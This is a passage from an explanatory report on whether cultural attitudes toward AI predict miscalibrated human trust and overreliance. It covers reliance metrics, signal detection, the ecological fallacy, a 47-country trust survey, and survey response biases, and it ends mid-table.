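# Do cultural attitudes toward machines predict miscalibrated trust in AI systems?

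## What it means for an attitude to predict misplaced trust

Opinion surveys regularly find that people in some countries speak of robots and artificial intelligence much more warmly than people in others. Separate research, begun by psychologists who studied pilots and plant operators, examines how people respond to a machine's advice and how often they notice that it is wrong. Together, they suggest that nurses and analysts may be quicker to accept an AI system's mistakes in countries where survey respondents report high trust in AI, and may reject good advice where respondents report suspicion. If this prediction holds, an organisation that deploys one system in many countries could put its extra checks where people most need them.

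Everyday English uses "trust" for several things that this report distinguishes. An *attitude toward AI* is a person's general evaluation of AI or robots, which surveys usually measure by agreement with statements. *Trust* is the expectation that a system will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one could be harmed. This definition follows *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by the engineers Lee and See on which most later models build. Lee and See also class trust as an attitude, but one toward a particular agent and concerning a particular goal. *Reliance* is acting on a system's output, whether or not one claims to trust the system.

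### The chain from attitude to error

Lee and See drew on the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, who argued that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For a national attitude to predict misplaced trust, the sequence must start with a general view of AI that raises or lowers a person's trust in the particular system they use. That trust must change how often they act on the system's output, and the change in reliance must then lead to errors.

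The first link is weak because a general attitude is not about any particular system. Lee and See report that, among people, there seems to be no reliable relationship between trusting others in general and trusting a specific person. A general disposition matters most when the situation is ambiguous, and less as experience with the other party builds up. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, measured something similar with AI. Their British participants read a description of a patient's symptoms, chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and waiting, saw advice from a language model, and chose again. Among the 146 whose first choice differed from the advice, switching to the advised option correlated 0.35 with trust in that piece of advice, 0.24 with a questionnaire on trust in automated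 systems, and 0.07 with a general propensity to trust technology. Participants filled in the questionnaires after deciding, so the 0.35 may partly reflect people justifying a choice they had just made. Even so, a survey question about AI in general most resembles the general propensity measure, which barely correlated with switching.

Trust in the system itself still leaves much of people's reliance unexplained. Lee and See write that "trust guides, but does not completely determine, reliance," because an operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that people who want to save time or reduce their workload may use a system they do not especially trust. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the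 evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between trust in the AI and following its recommendations, which is respectable for psychology and accounts for about 18% of the variation between participants.

Behaviour can also change while trust does not. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had 80 people judge whether images were mostly blue or mostly orange with the help of an automated aid. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for half of them and fell from 100% to 50% for the other half. Trust ratings stayed flat in both groups, but willingness to switch to the aid's answer drifted upward in one group and downward in the other. The drift was small, and only the difference between the two slopes was statistically significant.

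The last link, from reliance to error, can even be reversed. Lee and See describe an experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman gave people a questionnaire on complacency toward automation, then had them monitor an automated system for failures. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores caught 53.4% of the failures, while those with low scores caught 18.7%. Using the questionnaire to identify careless monitors would therefore have picked out the wrong people. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may adjust their trust more readily to what a machine can and cannot do.

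### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Researchers can tell whether a high trust score reflects misplaced trust only by comparing it with what the system can do. Lee and See define *calibration* as how closely a person's trust in automation matches its capabilities. *Miscalibrated trust* includes both overtrust, which exceeds those capabilities, and distrust, which falls short of them. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, restate the idea for newer systems as the gap between a system's perceived and actual trustworthiness.

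Lee and See add a second property, *resolution*, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A user may correctly judge that a system is right four times in five without knowing which outputs are wrong. Their trust then matches the system's reliability on average but does not help them judge any single output.

The standard terms for behaviour are *misuse* and *disuse*, as Parasuraman and Riley used them in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, which they traced largely to false alarms. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty. After its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Lee and See's example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated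 controllers. One psychological cause of misuse is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself.

### Measures of reliance

*Overreliance* is the share of wrong outputs that people follow, $F_w$. *Underreliance* is the share of correct outputs that they reject, $1 - F_c$, where $F_c$ is the share of correct outputs that they follow. To measure either, an experimenter must know the right answers.

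Many experiments use looser measures. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found that eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight reported *switching*, the share of decisions people changed after seeing the advice. They note that neither measure shows whether the advice was worth following.

Agreement is also a flawed measure because people can agree with a system they never looked at. Suppose a task has two possible answers, a system is right 80% of the time, and a person who ignores it is right 70% of the time for unrelated reasons. That person's answers will match 70% of the system's correct outputs and 30% of its wrong ones, so the person will appear to follow 62% of its outputs. Researchers usually address this by asking for an answer, showing the advice, asking again, and counting only the cases where the first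 answer differed from the advice. Holland and colleagues measured dependence this way, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does the same while separating correct from incorrect advice.

When the answer is a number, such as a price or a probability, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

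Someone who first values a car at 10,000, sees an AI estimate of 14,000 and settles on 13,000 has moved three-quarters of the way to the AI's estimate, so the advice has a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The calculation doesn't include the car's true value, so a weight of 0.75 may be sensible or a mistake.

The *checking rate* is the share of outputs a person verifies before accepting or rejecting them. It must be recorded separately because a person can check an output and still miss the error, or reject one on a hunch without checking. Wariness may do some good by leading people to check more. In the fact-checking experiment, trust in the AI correlated negatively with use of the underlying evidence (−0.29), and one participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

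### How equal reliance can hide unequal error

Let $a$ be the system's accuracy, the share of its outputs that are correct. The share of all outputs that people follow is then

$$F = aF_c + (1-a)F_w$$

Suppose $a = 0.8$. Group A follows 80% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones, so $F = 0.8 \times 0.80 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 0.72$. Group B follows 72% of each kind, so $F$ is again 0.72. Over 1,000 outputs the two groups look like this:

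| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs followed (of 800) | 640 | 576 |
| Wrong outputs followed (of 200) | 80 | 144 |
| All outputs followed | 720 | 720 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 160 | 224 |

A researcher who recorded only how often each group followed the system overall would report no difference between them, even though group B accepts 72% of the system's errors and group A accepts 40%.

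The total share of outputs a group follows also depends on the system's accuracy. If accuracy rises to 95% and both groups keep the same habits, group A follows 78% of outputs and group B still follows 72%. Group A then looks more trusting, though it accepts far fewer errors. A comparison of countries that used systems of different accuracy could mislead in the same way.

Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, splits each pair of proportions into two quantities. One is the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, written $d'$. The other, the criterion $c$, captures how readily people accept outputs of either kind:

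$$d' = z(F_c) - z(F_w) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(F_c) + z(F_w)\right]$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes about 0.84. For group A, $d'$ is 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.1. For group B, it is 0 because members accept 72% of outputs regardless of their content. A lower $c$ means greater willingness to accept, and $c$ is about −0.29 for A and −0.58 for B. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends separating $d'$ from $c$ because accuracy and agreement rates can hide a change in how much evidence people require before accepting an output.

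A warmer attitude could plausibly change the criterion without changing $d'$, since liking AI in general does not help anyone identify which outputs are wrong. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found a change of this kind in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment of the photographs with one of the specifications. Showing people that the two assessments agreed made them follow the advice more often, although the AI was 75% accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. Participants became no better at telling good advice from bad.

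Whether extra willingness to accept AI outputs does harm depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Suppose group A comes to like AI more, keeps its $d'$ of 1.1, and now accepts 91% of correct outputs and 60% of wrong ones. Its overreliance has risen by half. But over 1,000 outputs it now rejects 72 correct ones and accepts 120 wrong ones, so its total mistakes fall from 240 to 192. (Accepting every output would have produced 200 mistakes, fewer than the group originally made.) If accepting a wrong output is four times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the change does harm, because the weighted total rises from 480 to 552. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines overreliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. A country whose people accept more wrong outputs than their neighbours therefore has more overreliance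 as measured by $F_w$, but its people don't necessarily make worse decisions.

### An assistant that people rated as unreliable and still followed

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, recorded both what people said about an AI assistant and what they did with its advice. In the first of four experiments, 123 American undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an assistant that ran on the language model GPT-4.5 and was instructed to argue for an assigned answer. For one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students learned the correct answer after each one. On the fifth question, the assistant always disagreed with the student.

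These students had noticed the assistant's record. They rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among students whose assistant had always been right. They still adopted its answer on 61% of the final questions, though uncertainty about their own first answers would have led them to do so about 40% of the time by chance. The 61% does not measure $F_w$, because the assistant argued for the correct answer on the final question half the time. The researchers had also picked a question the student felt unsure about, which made the student easy to persuade.

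Students in the second experiment were not told the correct answers. They still estimated that the always-right assistant had erred less often than the always-wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed the two about equally often, 90% and 89% of the time. The third experiment measures overreliance more clearly, because on the final question the assistant always argued for the wrong answer after the student had answered correctly with high confidence. Without feedback, students gave in 38% of the time to an assistant that had always been right and 48% of the time to one that had always been wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. With feedback, the figures were 67% and 21%.

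Jones and colleagues note that self-reports mostly tracked reliance across the four experiments. Students usually rated the better assistant above the worse one, but their ratings did not show how much they followed the assistants' advice. Without feedback, the ratings reflected differences in quality that the students' behaviour did not. These findings compare group averages in one country, and the students gave their ratings after the conversations. A national survey is further removed from behaviour because it asks about AI in general, and before people use a particular system.

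### Countries and individuals

The claim that people who trust AI more accept more of its errors can be about individuals or countries, and it can be true of one but false of the other. The table shows three invented countries with three people in each. Attitude is scored from 1 to 10, and the last columns give the percentage of wrong outputs each person accepts.

| Country | Attitudes | Mean attitude | Wrong outputs accepted (%) | Mean accepted (%) |
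|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 30, 25, 20 | 25 |
| Y | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 45, 40, 35 | 40 |
| Z | 6, 7, 8 | 7 | 60, 55, 50 | 55 |

Within each country, people with warmer attitudes accept fewer errors, and the correlation is −1. Across the three national averages, the correlation is +1. Pooling all nine people gives +0.71, which hides the negative correlation within countries.

Both correlations can hold at once. Perhaps the enthusiasts in each country have used such systems longer and know where they fail, while employers in Z leave less time for checking than employers in X, and newspapers in Z happen to cover AI favorably. The country-level correlation would then reflect working conditions, and the individual one would reflect experience. Statisticians use the term "ecological fallacy" for treating a group-level correlation as if it applied to individuals. A company deciding which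 national office needs a second reviewer could use the country-level figure even if attitudes don't cause misplaced trust, but a manager in Z who kept enthusiasts from reviewing would lose the best reviewers.

Published findings on culture and trust are often at the country level. Lee and See cite a study in which differences in social trust between countries accounted for over 64% of the variance in internet adoption. That is a very strong relationship between countries, but it doesn't show whether the more trusting people within a country went online first.

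### What a direct test needs

To test the forecast directly, researchers would need attitude scores that mean the same thing in every country (measurement invariance). They would also have to give everyone the same task, with the same difficulty and rewards, and an equally accurate system. Otherwise, differences in $a$ could be mistaken for differences between people. Ideally, they would measure participants' attitudes before those same participants perform the task, so that one dataset could provide both the individual-level and country-level correlations.

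Measuring misplaced trust also requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and found that those who trusted their chosen system more were also more confident that their trust matched its performance. Rehman did not measure that performance and states that the result concerns perceived calibration. Users who overtrusted their system could give the same answers. Even when the correct answers are known, there must be enough wrong outputs to estimate $F_w$ precisely. In a session of 20 outputs at 80% accuracy, each participant sees four errors, so an individual's $F_w$ can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Planting extra errors in the test allows a finer measurement.

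The hardest requirement to meet is having enough countries, because a country-level correlation treats each country as a single data point, however many people take part. With three countries, the ranking by attitude will match the ranking by errors accepted one time in six by chance. If the true correlation between national averages were 0.5, researchers would need about 29 countries for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If it were 0.3, they would need about 85. Neighbouring countries share languages and histories, so the number needed is higher still. Testing whether attitudes predict errors among individuals is much easier, since 85 people in one city would be enough for a correlation of 0.3. An experiment in two or three countries can still show that the groups differ in how many wrong outputs they accept, but not that attitudes are the reason, because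 schooling, familiarity with the task, or any other difference between the countries would explain the result equally well.

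## The 47-country survey of trust in AI and unchecked use

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. It asked how far they trust AI and, if they use it at work, how often they have skipped checking it. The survey can show whether more employees admit to unchecked use in countries where more people say they trust AI, but it cannot measure overreliance because nobody performed a task or saw an output known to be wrong.

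### The sample and the trust questions

The researchers work at the University of Melbourne, which funded the survey jointly with KPMG, a professional services firm that advises companies on AI. They state that they conducted the survey independently. The funding matters most for the recommendations that organisations invest in AI training and governance, because firms like KPMG sell those services. It has a less obvious bearing on comparisons between countries, such as Nigeria and Finland.

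The panel company Dynata supplied between 1,001 and 1,098 respondents per country, chosen to match the adult population on age, gender and region. They answered online, in their own language or in English. In many emerging economies, the samples did not match the population on education. In India 87% of respondents had a university degree, in Nigeria 78% and in China 76%, compared with 44% in Australia. Respondents in China, Egypt and Nigeria were also more urban than the general population. The differences between countries remained when Gillespie and colleagues controlled for age and education. That adjustment doesn't account for other ways in which people who join online panels differ from the general population, such as how much they like technology.

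Each respondent read about one of four kinds of AI, picked at random: generative AI, AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, AI that helps managers hire and promote, or AI in general. Respondents then answered seven questions about how willing they were to rely on the system's output, share information with it, and trust it. Answers ranged from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing".

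These questions measure something closer to an intention to rely on AI than to the expectation that Lee and See call trust. The distinction affects the totals, since 65% of people across all countries agreed that AI gives accurate output and a helpful service, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Willingness also varied with the system's purpose, at 52% for healthcare and 42% for hiring. Healthcare was the most trusted use in 42 of the 47 countries, which suggests that people in very different places were responding to the same features of the systems described.

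### Advanced and emerging economies

Gillespie and colleagues grouped the countries by the International Monetary Fund's classification, which counts 17 of them, including China, as emerging economies. People in those 17 countries gave more positive answers about AI to nearly every question than people in the other countries did.

| | Advanced economies (%) | Emerging economies (%) |
|---|---|---|
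| Willing to trust AI | 39 | 57 |
| See AI as trustworthy | 52 | 69 |
| Accept its use at least moderately | 65 | 84 |
| Use it regularly | 58 | 80 |
| Have had some AI training | 32 | 50 |
| Believe they can use it effectively | 51 | 74 |

"Regularly" is used loosely here, since it includes anyone who uses AI every few months. The share of people willing to trust AI ranged from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria. The ranges for advanced and emerging economies overlap. Norway (54%) and Spain (51%) are well above Poland (41%), which counts as an emerging economy.

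The survey also points to factors other than culture that may explain the gap. In the researchers' statistical model, the strongest predictor of trust was whether people thought current laws and safeguards made AI safe and had confidence in the organisations that develop and use it. The pattern also holds between countries. Calculated from the national averages in the survey's appendix, the correlation across all 47 countries is 0.91 between trust in AI and the perceived adequacy of safeguards, and 0.85 between trust and the share of people with AI training. Neither correlation identifies a cause. People who like AI may assume that somebody is regulating it properly, and a national habit of giving generous answers to survey scales would raise both averages at once. Still, a Nigerian who trusts AI because training made it useful could have the same trust score as one who trusts it because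 of a cultural attitude to machines, so the score alone doesn't separate the two reasons.

Economic prospects are another possible explanation. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025), a summary of the polling firm's annual survey in 30 countries, reports that excitement about AI seems tied to people's economic outlook. Gillespie and colleagues similarly suggest that AI may make up for a shortage of doctors or good information that people in richer countries do not face. In their survey, 82% of people in emerging economies said they had experienced or observed benefits from AI, compared with 65% in advanced ones.

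Changes over time also count against a purely cultural explanation. The team had surveyed different respondents in 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. By 2024 the share of Japanese willing to rely on AI had fallen from 43% to 21%, and the share of Brazilians from 67% to 53%. Excitement about AI rose from 57% to 75% in South Korea and dropped from 58% to 35% in France. National cultures don't change that much in two years. But the countries stayed in roughly the same order. India, China, South Africa, Brazil and Singapore had the five highest averages for willingness to rely on AI in both years, and the correlation between the two sets of national averages is 0.92. Their relative positions therefore seem to reflect something durable, which could be culture, income, education, or the kind of person who answers online surveys in each place.

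Other polls help test that last possibility, though they ask different questions. Gillespie and colleagues cite a survey by Ipsos and Google that also found AI use and favourable attitudes to be especially high in emerging economies. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries. Between January and April 2025, interviewers spoke face to face with people in ten of them, including India, Nigeria, Brazil and South Africa, and by telephone with people in thirteen others, including Japan and Germany. The face-to-face interviews reached Indians and Nigerians who would never join an online panel.

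It also creates a new problem for comparing countries, because interviewers spoke to people face to face in most of the poorer ones and by phone in most of the richer ones. People may sound more agreeable in person. Pew Research Center also studied whether respondents trust their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI, but a person can distrust all four and still accept whatever a chatbot says.

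### What employees said about checking

The survey answers closest to overreliance come from employees who use AI at work. Of these employees, 66% said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Gillespie and colleagues group these answers with others, such as putting in less effort (72%), as complacent use.

Both headline figures include everyone who chose any answer other than "never". The 66% who said they relied on AI output without evaluating it consists of 24% who did so rarely and 42% who did so sometimes, often or very often. For mistakes, the 56% consists of 25% who answered "rarely" and 31% who chose a more frequent option. The 66% therefore includes both employees who once pasted an AI-written sentence into an email without rereading it and employees who never check anything.

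In a separate set of questions, employees reported how often they verify AI output before using it, consider a tool's limitations, evaluate its output critically, and reflect on whether they are using it appropriately or ethically. About half said they did such things most of the time or always. The researchers call this critical engagement. It is the survey's closest measure of how often employees check AI output, but it relies on self-reports rather than a count of actual checks.

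Neither set of answers shows whether the unchecked output was wrong. Accepting a correct output without checking it saves time and does no harm. If a tool is right 95% of the time on routine tasks, a person who checks only the important outputs may be using it well, but would still be counted in the 66%.

The question about mistakes covers actual errors, but employees can report only the ones they discover. Someone who never checks may go on believing the work was fine, while someone who checks carefully, or has a careful boss, will learn of more mistakes. More reported mistakes could therefore mean worse checking or better detection. Gillespie and colleagues also note that some of these mistakes may come from misreading an AI recommendation, in which case the output could have been correct.

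### Unchecked use by country

The survey's main report gives the share of unchecked use only for all countries combined, so on its own it cannot show whether unchecked use is more common where trust is higher. The country figures are in separate two-page profiles, which *Country Insights* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) describes as covering complacent use in each of the 47 countries. Figures for all 47 would give an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.4 between trust and unchecked use.

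Australia is among the countries more suspicious of AI. In the Australian profile from the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 36% of people were willing to trust AI. Yet among employees who used AI, 57% had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 59% had made mistakes because of AI.

The two percentages describe different groups, so they don't establish that Australians rely on something they distrust. The 36% refers to all Australian adults in the sample, including people who have never used a chatbot. The 57% refers only to employees who chose to use AI, which 41% of Australian employees had not done. Those who do use it probably trust it more than the average Australian. If two-thirds of the Australian sample had jobs, as in the survey as a whole, the 57% is based on only roughly 400 people and has a margin of error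 of about five points either way.

The figures for China, Nigeria and New Zealand come from country profiles that the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) published. The same survey's figures for the United States come from the CHRO Association, a body for heads of human resources, and those for the United Kingdom come from the news site Bailiwick Express. The table's first two columns cover all adults surveyed, and the last two cover employees who use AI.

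| Country | Willing to trust AI (%) | Use AI regularly (%) | Relied on output without evaluating it (%) | Made mistakes because of AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 79 | 92 | 72 | 61 |
| China | 68 | 89 | 78 | 73 |
| United Kingdom | 42 | 52 | 58 | 54 |
| United States | 41 | 53 | 58 | 57 |
| Australia | 36 | 50 | 57 | 59 |
| New Zealand | 34 | 50 | 51 | 46 |

Across these six countries, the correlation between trust and unchecked use is 0.92, much stronger than most correlations in this field. This is the pattern one would expect if national attitudes predicted careless use, but it is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The countries form two clusters, a pair of high-trust emerging economies and four rich English-speaking countries, and almost any difference between the clusters would produce a high correlation. The pattern reverses within the first cluster, where Nigerians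 trust AI more than the Chinese do but fewer of them report unchecked use. Among the other four countries, the differences in unchecked use are mostly too small to separate from sampling error.

Mistakes follow trust less closely. Nigerians are more than twice as likely as Australians to say they trust AI, but the shares of AI-using employees who report mistakes are 61% and 59%. (In India, where 76% trust AI, the University of Melbourne and KPMG put the figure at 73%, the same as in China.)

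### More use, more candour or more trust

Regular use correlates with unchecked use at 0.95 in the same six countries, slightly more strongly than trust does. Trust and regular use correlate with each other at 0.98, so we can't tell from six countries which of them matters. It would be more informative to compare countries where higher trust doesn't go with higher use. In Hungary 54% of people trust AI and 50% use it regularly, while in Lithuania 34% trust it and 69% use it regularly. AI users should report more unchecked use in Hungary if trust leads people to skip checks, and in Lithuania if the amount of use is what matters.

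There is a simple reason to expect use to matter, which is that frequent users have more chances to skip a check. If a person skips the check on a share $p$ of outputs and uses $n$ outputs, the probability of having skipped at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose every employee in the world skips 2% of checks. After a year, someone who uses one output a month has a 22% chance of having skipped at least one check. The chance is 64% for someone who uses 50 outputs, about one a week, and above 99% for someone who uses 250, one for each working day. A survey that asks whether people have *ever* relied on unevaluated output therefore makes daily users look more careless than monthly users, even though both check at the same rate. The answer "rarely" has the same problem to a lesser degree, because people may judge frequency by counting occasions instead of estimating a proportion.

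Among employees who use AI at work, about 28% in emerging economies use it daily, compared with 18% in advanced economies. Gillespie and colleagues found that frequency of use strongly predicted complacent and inappropriate use among individuals. They therefore adjusted for frequency when they compared age groups, income groups, and people with and without training. They did not adjust the national percentages in the country profiles.

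Comparing students with employees provides a rough check on this explanation. More students use AI regularly (83%, compared with 58% of employees), and more of those who use it have relied on output without evaluating it (76%, compared with 66%). But 52% of them say they regularly engage with AI critically, about the same as employees. We would expect this pattern if both groups check at similar rates and students use AI more, though the groups also differ in age and in the consequences they face for mistakes.

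National differences could also come from how candidly people answered. The survey was anonymous, but the researchers warn that people may still have concealed behaviour they thought would look bad, and the shame attached to unchecked work may vary by country. Where managers praise any use of AI, people may see relying on it without checking as efficient and be more willing to report it.

Greater candour seems a poor explanation for Nigeria's higher rate of reported unevaluated use, unless people there find skipped checks much less embarrassing than broken rules. If Nigerians were just readier to confess, they should also report more of the other behaviours in the country profiles. But 44% of Nigerian AI users said they had broken workplace policies on AI, the same share as in Australia and the US, and 44% said they had used AI inappropriately, compared with 46% of Australians. The share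 reporting unevaluated use, by contrast, was 15 points higher than in Australia. Candour remains a possible explanation for China, where every admission is more common than in Australia. In China, 75% reported inappropriate use, compared with 46% of Australians, and 87% had presented AI-generated content as their own, compared with 51% of Australians.

Differences in who uses AI also complicate the comparison. About 93% of Chinese employees had used AI at work at least occasionally, so the Chinese figure describes nearly the whole workforce. The Australian figure leaves out the 41% who had not used it, and they may include the country's most cautious people. If they started using AI and checked everything, Australia's rate of unchecked use would fall without any change in current users' behavior.

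### Trust and checking among individual employees

The survey gives more evidence about individuals than about countries. Gillespie and colleagues built a statistical model of critical engagement among employees whose organisations use AI. Trust in AI at work had a coefficient of −0.24, which means that if the other factors in the model are equal, an employee whose trust is one standard deviation higher scores about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on critical engagement. The other factors were AI literacy (0.41), benefits experienced from AI at work (0.21), responsible AI governance in the organisation (0.11) and negative impacts experienced (0.06).

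This is the survey's best evidence that trust goes with less checking. The researchers conclude that too much trust may make employees less inclined to scrutinise AI. They also caution that the model cannot establish causation, because everyone answered all the questions at one time. For example, employees who have stopped checking AI may come to trust it because they no longer see its errors.

But trusting employees are not otherwise like their colleagues. They tend to know more about AI and to have gained more from it, and both of these go with *more* critical engagement. In a model of this kind, the plain correlation between trust and critical engagement is the sum of each factor's coefficient multiplied by that factor's correlation with trust. Gillespie and colleagues report that trust at work correlates between 0.23 and 0.45 with the various measures of AI knowledge, skill and training,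 and 0.53 with experienced benefits. Leaving out the two smallest factors, the sum is roughly

$$-0.24 + 0.41 \times (0.23 \text{ to } 0.45) + 0.21 \times 0.53 \approx -0.03 \text{ to } +0.06$$

The calculation is rough, partly because the published correlations and the model may not cover exactly the same employees, but it gives an overall relationship close to zero. A manager could learn little about which employees check least by asking them how much they trust AI, unless the manager also accounted for how much each employee knows about the technology.

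Among employees with some AI training, 53% engage critically with AI most of the time or always, compared with 40% of those without training. Trained employees also report more complacent and inappropriate use, 63% against 46%. Both differences persist after adjustment for how often employees use AI. Gillespie and colleagues speculate that trained employees may trust AI too much, may have picked up bad habits before their employers wrote any rules, or may feel that their expertise entitles them to decide when a check is necessary. If the last explanation is right, some of their unchecked use reflects a judgement about which outputs are safe to accept.

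## How survey answers can differ when attitudes do not

In the 47-country survey, Nigerians were about three times as likely as Finns to be willing to trust AI. Respondents answered by picking a point on a scale, which people in different countries may use differently. Gaps between national averages can also come from a translator's word choices or from who joins a survey panel. Such gaps don't help predict overreliance, because someone who picks higher numbers on a questionnaire won't necessarily accept more wrong outputs at work.

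### Habits of answering

A *response style* is a habit of answering survey questions in a certain way regardless of their content. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Suppose true attitudes toward AI average 3.0 on a five-point scale in both country A and country B. People in A answer as they feel, while people in B add 0.4 to every answer. On the statement "AI will make this world a better place", A averages 3.0 and B averages 3.4.

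A reverse-worded statement, such as "AI creates problems rather than solving them", reveals the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. Agreeing with it indicates a more negative attitude toward AI, so on a 1-to-5 scale researchers subtract each answer to it from 6 before averaging.

| | Country A | Country B | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable statement | 3.0 | 3.4 | +0.4 |
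| Unfavourable statement, after reversal | 3.0 | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| Average of the two | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

Both statements come from ATTARI-12, which has six favourable and six unfavourable statements and is part of *ATTARI*, a collection of free questionnaires from Chemnitz University of Technology. By contrast, the AIAS-4, which Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025) tested in three countries, has four statements, all favourable. The Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale (NARS) is mostly unfavourable, and Xia and LeTendre (2020) explain in *Robots for Future Classrooms* that researchers reverse the scores of only 3 of its 14 items. The same habit of adding 0.4 to each answer would make country B look fonder of AI on the AIAS-4 and more hostile to robots on the NARS, where totals run from 14 to 70 and country B's would rise by 3.2 points.

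Real data allow a rough check for acquiescence. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries about military AI. They also asked respondents to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed with four statements about AI's benefits and four about its risks.

| | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| China | 5.24 | 4.56 |
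| Taiwan | 5.00 | 5.12 |
| United Kingdom | 4.37 | 5.39 |

Chinese respondents scored 0.87 higher than the British on the benefit statements and 0.83 lower on the risk statements, whereas a general tendency to agree would have raised both scores. Reverse-scoring the risk statements therefore leaves an overall gap of 0.85. Taiwan's lead over the UK shrinks more, from 0.63 on benefits alone to 0.45, as it would if Taiwanese respondents added about 0.18 to every answer.

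Other answers in the survey also suggest acquiescence in Taiwan. Respondents there averaged 5.31 on the statement that their country should do everything, including using military force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states, and 5.48 on the statement that military force is never justified. The British averages were 5.35 and 3.66. Still, as Jungherr and colleagues note, a person can sincerely see AI as both very beneficial and very risky, so the 0.18 may partly reflect real opinions.

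Some people also favour the ends of a scale and others the middle. Suppose that in each of two countries 70% of people like AI and 30% dislike it, equally strongly. On a five-point scale, people in one country answer with 4s and 2s, for a mean of 3.4, while people in the other answer with 5s and 1s, for a mean of 3.8. Reverse-worded statements don't fix this, because an enthusiast who gave a 5 to the original statement gives a 1 to the reversed one, and reverse scoring turns that back into a 5. Reporting the share who agree would remove the false gap, since it is 70% in both countries. But that share falls if people in one country choose the midpoint whenever their opinion is mild.

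### Comparing oneself with compatriots

Many survey questions, such as how good someone is at using AI, have no fixed unit, so people often answer them by comparing themselves with those around them. An accountant who uses a chatbot once a week may call herself experienced in an office where nobody else uses one, and a beginner in an office where everybody uses one daily. Psychologists call this the reference-group effect.

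When people rate themselves against their compatriots, their answers usually hide real differences between countries. If everyone did this, every country would average near the middle of the scale, however skilled its people were. The same habit can create a false difference when the people surveyed are unlike the compatriots they have in mind. Nearly nine in ten Indian respondents to the 47-country survey had degrees. If they compared their ability with that of Indians in general, most would rate themselves above average, while most people in a representative sample would not. This may explain some of the difference Gillespie and colleagues found between countries in how far people believe they can use AI effectively. Questions about trusting AI are less affected, because respondents rate AI instead of themselves.

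### Words that change in translation

Jungherr and colleagues wrote their questionnaire in German. Translators at the polling firm Ipsos translated it into English, then translated the English version into the other languages. Linguists who had not worked on the translations reviewed them. Still, two of the four statements about AI's risks are firmer in German than in English.

| Statement in English | Meaning of the German | Germany | UK | Gap |
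|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI "is likely to cause" widespread job displacement and unemployment | AI "will" destroy many jobs and cause high unemployment | 4.49 | 5.36 | 0.87 |
| Unchecked AI "could pose" existential threats | Uncontrolled AI "will" be an existential threat | 5.03 | 5.60 | 0.57 |
| We "risk losing control" over our lives | Same | 5.05 | 5.34 | 0.29 |
| AI "will allow" parties to manipulate voters more successfully | Same | 5.11 | 5.28 | 0.17 |

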